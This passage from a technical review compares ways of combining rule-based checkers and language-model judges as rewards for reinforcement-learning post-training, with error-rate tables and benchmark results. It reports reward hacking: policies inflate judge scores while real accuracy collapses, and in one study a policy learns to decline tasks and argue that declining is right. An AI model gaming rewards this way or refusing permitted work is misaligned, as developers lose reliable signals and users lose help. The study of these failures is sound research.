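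Suppose the judge gives wrong answers 0.8 on average and right answers 0.6. With a perfect checker, all four expressions are positive for the settings in the table. With a checker that accepts only 10.1% of right answers and 0.3% of wrong ones, the equally weighted sum comes to −0.05, so wrong answers earn more on average. An equally weighted sum never ranks a failing answer above a passing one, but that helps little when nine out of ten right answers fail. The gate comes to +0.06, the narrow bands to +0.08, and bands with a half-width of 0.2 to only +0.02.

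The gate's expression is negative only if b/a is larger than t/f. For this checker, t/f is about 34, so the judge would have to score wrong answers more than about 34 times as high as right ones to make the expression negative. A gate can therefore tolerate a checker that rejects too many answers, although it rarely gives any reward, but it is much more vulnerable to a checker that accepts too many.

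### How often checkers and reward models are wrong

The strict checker in that example is real. Tao and colleagues tested several checkers on 750 answers that three language models wrote to the problems in HardVerify-Math. They also turned their reward model into a checker by accepting every answer that scored above a threshold. The last column applies the formula from *Rate or Fate?* to a policy that answers correctly half the time. A perfect checker would give a gap of 2.00.

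| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | t − f | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Rule-based, math_verify in the verl training library | 68.4% | 0% | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Rule-based, separate math_verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 | 0.98 |
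| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The choice of rule-based checker matters a lot. If each prompt gets eight answers, half of them right on average, and errors are independent, math_reward would leave about 65% of groups without a pass, while the best rule-based checker would leave about 4%. Under a gate, the model learns nothing from those groups, even though nearly all contain right answers.

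At a threshold of 1, the reward model accepts most right answers but, unlike the checker, also accepts almost half of the wrong ones, so it would make a poor gate. It is more useful for ranking. In groups that contained both passes and fails, Tao and colleagues found that a passing answer outscored a failing one 79% of the time on average, with a median of 92%, but in 13.7% of groups the reward model did little better or worse than a coin flip. The checker supplied the labels for this test, so some of the reward model's apparent mistakes may be right answers that the checker rejected.

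### Errors that the policy learns to exploit

These error rates come from fixed sets of answers, but during training the policy's answers shift towards whatever earns reward. Gupta and Joshi therefore conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate. In one experiment they cite, flipping the reward on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%, although a different model collapsed at 30%. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer with a particular feature that the policy could easily produce, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

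Tao and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained on the reward model's score alone. With hard-to-verify training problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. With a mixture of easy and hard problems, accuracy reached about 80% at step 100 before collapsing. With easy-to-verify problems, it rose to about 80% and stayed there. The reward model had learned from problems with checkable answers, which may be why its scores were easier to exploit on the others.

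The reward-model-only runs in the main comparison scored well even after training on hard problems, so those figures presumably come from before the collapse. Sums and bands could still collapse in the same way, because they rely entirely on the judge's score when the checker rejects every answer. HERO did well on hard-to-verify problems, perhaps because enough answers still passed the checker to guide the policy.

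#### Repairing false fails with a second checker

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested whether a language model can recognize right answers that a rule-based checker rejects. They used GPT-4o to label 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. The rule-based checkers were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average. They rejected right answers more often when a stronger model had written them, so the problem can grow as the policy improves.

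Their hybrid checker runs the rules first, then uses a language model to recheck only the answers they reject. With an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model doing the rechecking, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the second checker. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the share of right answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 68% to 73%. The fine-tuned checker nevertheless did worse in training. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell, and the run eventually collapsed. Its best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely above the score with the rules alone.

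A gate doesn't protect against this, because the second checker determines what passes. But the type of model made a difference. A verifier that returns a verdict without first writing out its reasoning stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reward throughout training.

#### Judges that look reliable before training

A judge's agreement with a reference on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to whether a policy will learn to exploit the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores of a large reference model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Every policy trained with a judge that scored answers without reasoning first ended up with a high training reward and a falling score from the reference judge. Larger judges only delayed this. Rubrics raised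 a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policy still exploited that judge.

A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring had a lower agreement of 85.9, but the policy trained with it earned high scores from the reference judge. Many of those scores were undeserved, because the policy had learned to decline the task and argue that declining was the right response, and the judge scored this highly. The policy also beat the baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where a different model was the judge.

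An answer like this contains no revenue figure, so it would fail the check and get zero reward under a gate. An equally weighted sum could still give it a reward of up to 0.5. Creative writing has no such checker, so the developer doesn't have this protection there.

#### Exploiting a rubric

In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge's errors were also much less common before training. On answers from the untrained policy, false credit made up 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria and 19.8% on science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong judge. During training, a growing share of the weak judge's new credit was false, because GRPO reinforces answers that get credit whether or not they deserve it.

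On HealthBench, an outside test, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316 and was still rising at the end of training. The share of false credit rose by about the same amount for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel of judges. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrank while the policy was improving, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's reward kept rising, so it didn't show when to stop training.

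Errors in the rubric are harder to catch. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. This may explain why graders with and without the rubric disagreed about the policy trained with the strong judge. On medical prompts, panel members preferred the trained policy 85.8% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the original policy 78.4% of the time without the rubric. A gate would protect only what the checker tests, so the revenue figure could stay right while the policy fills the rest of the answer with dubious claims.

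### Choosing and combining judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science prompts with five judges. The policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

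In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o-mini was the best single judge on HealthBench, ahead of gpt-oss-120b. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their weak judge and gpt-oss-120b as their strong one. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, which may have favored it, but a judge from another family gave similar rankings, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. *Judging the Judges* also asked for one overall rating per answer, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues asked for a verdict on each criterion.

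Averaging two judges did worse than using the better one alone. A pair that scored 0.296 and 0.338 separately scored 0.307 together. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most raised this to 0.347. To drop an answer, the method replaces its reward with the mean reward of the remaining answers, which makes its advantage zero. With a different pair, weighting each judge by its confidence and dropping disagreements gave 0.364.

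| Training signal | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 0.296 | 0.345 |
| Best single judge | 0.339 | 0.406 |
| Confidence weighting, disagreements kept | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| Confidence weighting, disagreements dropped | 0.364 | 0.412 |

The gain on GPQA Diamond is not statistically significant over five training runs. The method is also sensitive to the disagreement threshold. On a subset of HealthBench, the score was 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% dropped and 0.301 with 9% dropped. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between runs are large.

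A developer could try the same thing with a check and a judge by dropping answers on which the two strongly disagree. In the revenue group, this would catch the false fail on A and the inflated score on D. It would miss the false pass on C and the inflated score on B, because there the check and the judge agree. It would also drop C when both signals are right, because the check fails the wrong figure while the judge gives the sound method a high score.

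### Using the judge only in some groups

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AWPO*, adjust the judge's influence separately for each group. They train models to call software tools. Rules score each call for format and for how closely it matches a reference, which gives the outcome reward. A judge scores the reasoning between 0 and 1, and adding this to the outcome reward gives the mixed reward. AWPO computes GRPO advantages for both and combines them:

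weight = std(mixed) / (std(outcome) + std(mixed))

A = (1 − weight) × A(outcome) + weight × A(mixed)

The weight drops to zero when the formula gives a value at or above a chosen cap, which Lin and colleagues treat as a sign that errors by the judge may dominate. It also drops to zero when the group's average outcome reward has reached its maximum, since the judge can't help raise it further. AWPO also gives more weight to prompts of medium difficulty and limits the update size when it relies heavily on the judge.

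AWPO estimates the judge's reliability from the spread of the rewards, without checking whether the scores are right, so the estimate can be wrong. In the revenue group, the mixed reward's weight is 0.56 if the cap allows it. The inflated score on D narrows the spread of the mixed reward and lowers the weight to 0.46, which helps. But the inflated score on B widens the spread and raises the weight to 0.60, so the judge's mistake makes the mixed reward count for more.

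When every answer has the same outcome reward, the formula gives a weight of almost 1. Any cap below 1 then switches the judge off, and the group gives no update. This prevents updates based only on the judge's scores, which sums and bands allow, including updates in which normalization amplifies noise. But it also leaves the judge unused when the outcome reward can't distinguish between answers, which seems to conflict with the stated aim of using the judge when the outcome reward barely varies. Such ties are less common than with a pass/fail check because the outcome reward gives partial credit.

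The table gives percentage accuracy on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The version that always uses the mixed reward keeps AWPO's other components.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, outcome reward only | Mixed reward in every group | AWPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.6 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.0 | 41.6 | 48.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0 | 36.0 | 38.1 | 40.5 |

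Adjusting the judge's influence added 2.4 to 4.0 points compared with using the mixed reward everywhere. On the overall leaderboard, AWPO's lead over GRPO with the outcome reward was smaller, at 0.8 to 2.8 points. On API-Bank, another test of tool use, AWPO scored 1.2 to 3.2 points higher than GRPO overall. Its largest gain was on the hardest tasks, where the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 40.5% to 55.7%.

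The judge's changing weight explains only part of these results. For the 4-billion-parameter model, multi-turn accuracy fell by 7.5 points without the extra weight on medium-difficulty prompts, by 4.9 with a constant limit on the update size, and by 4.0 when every group used the mixed reward.
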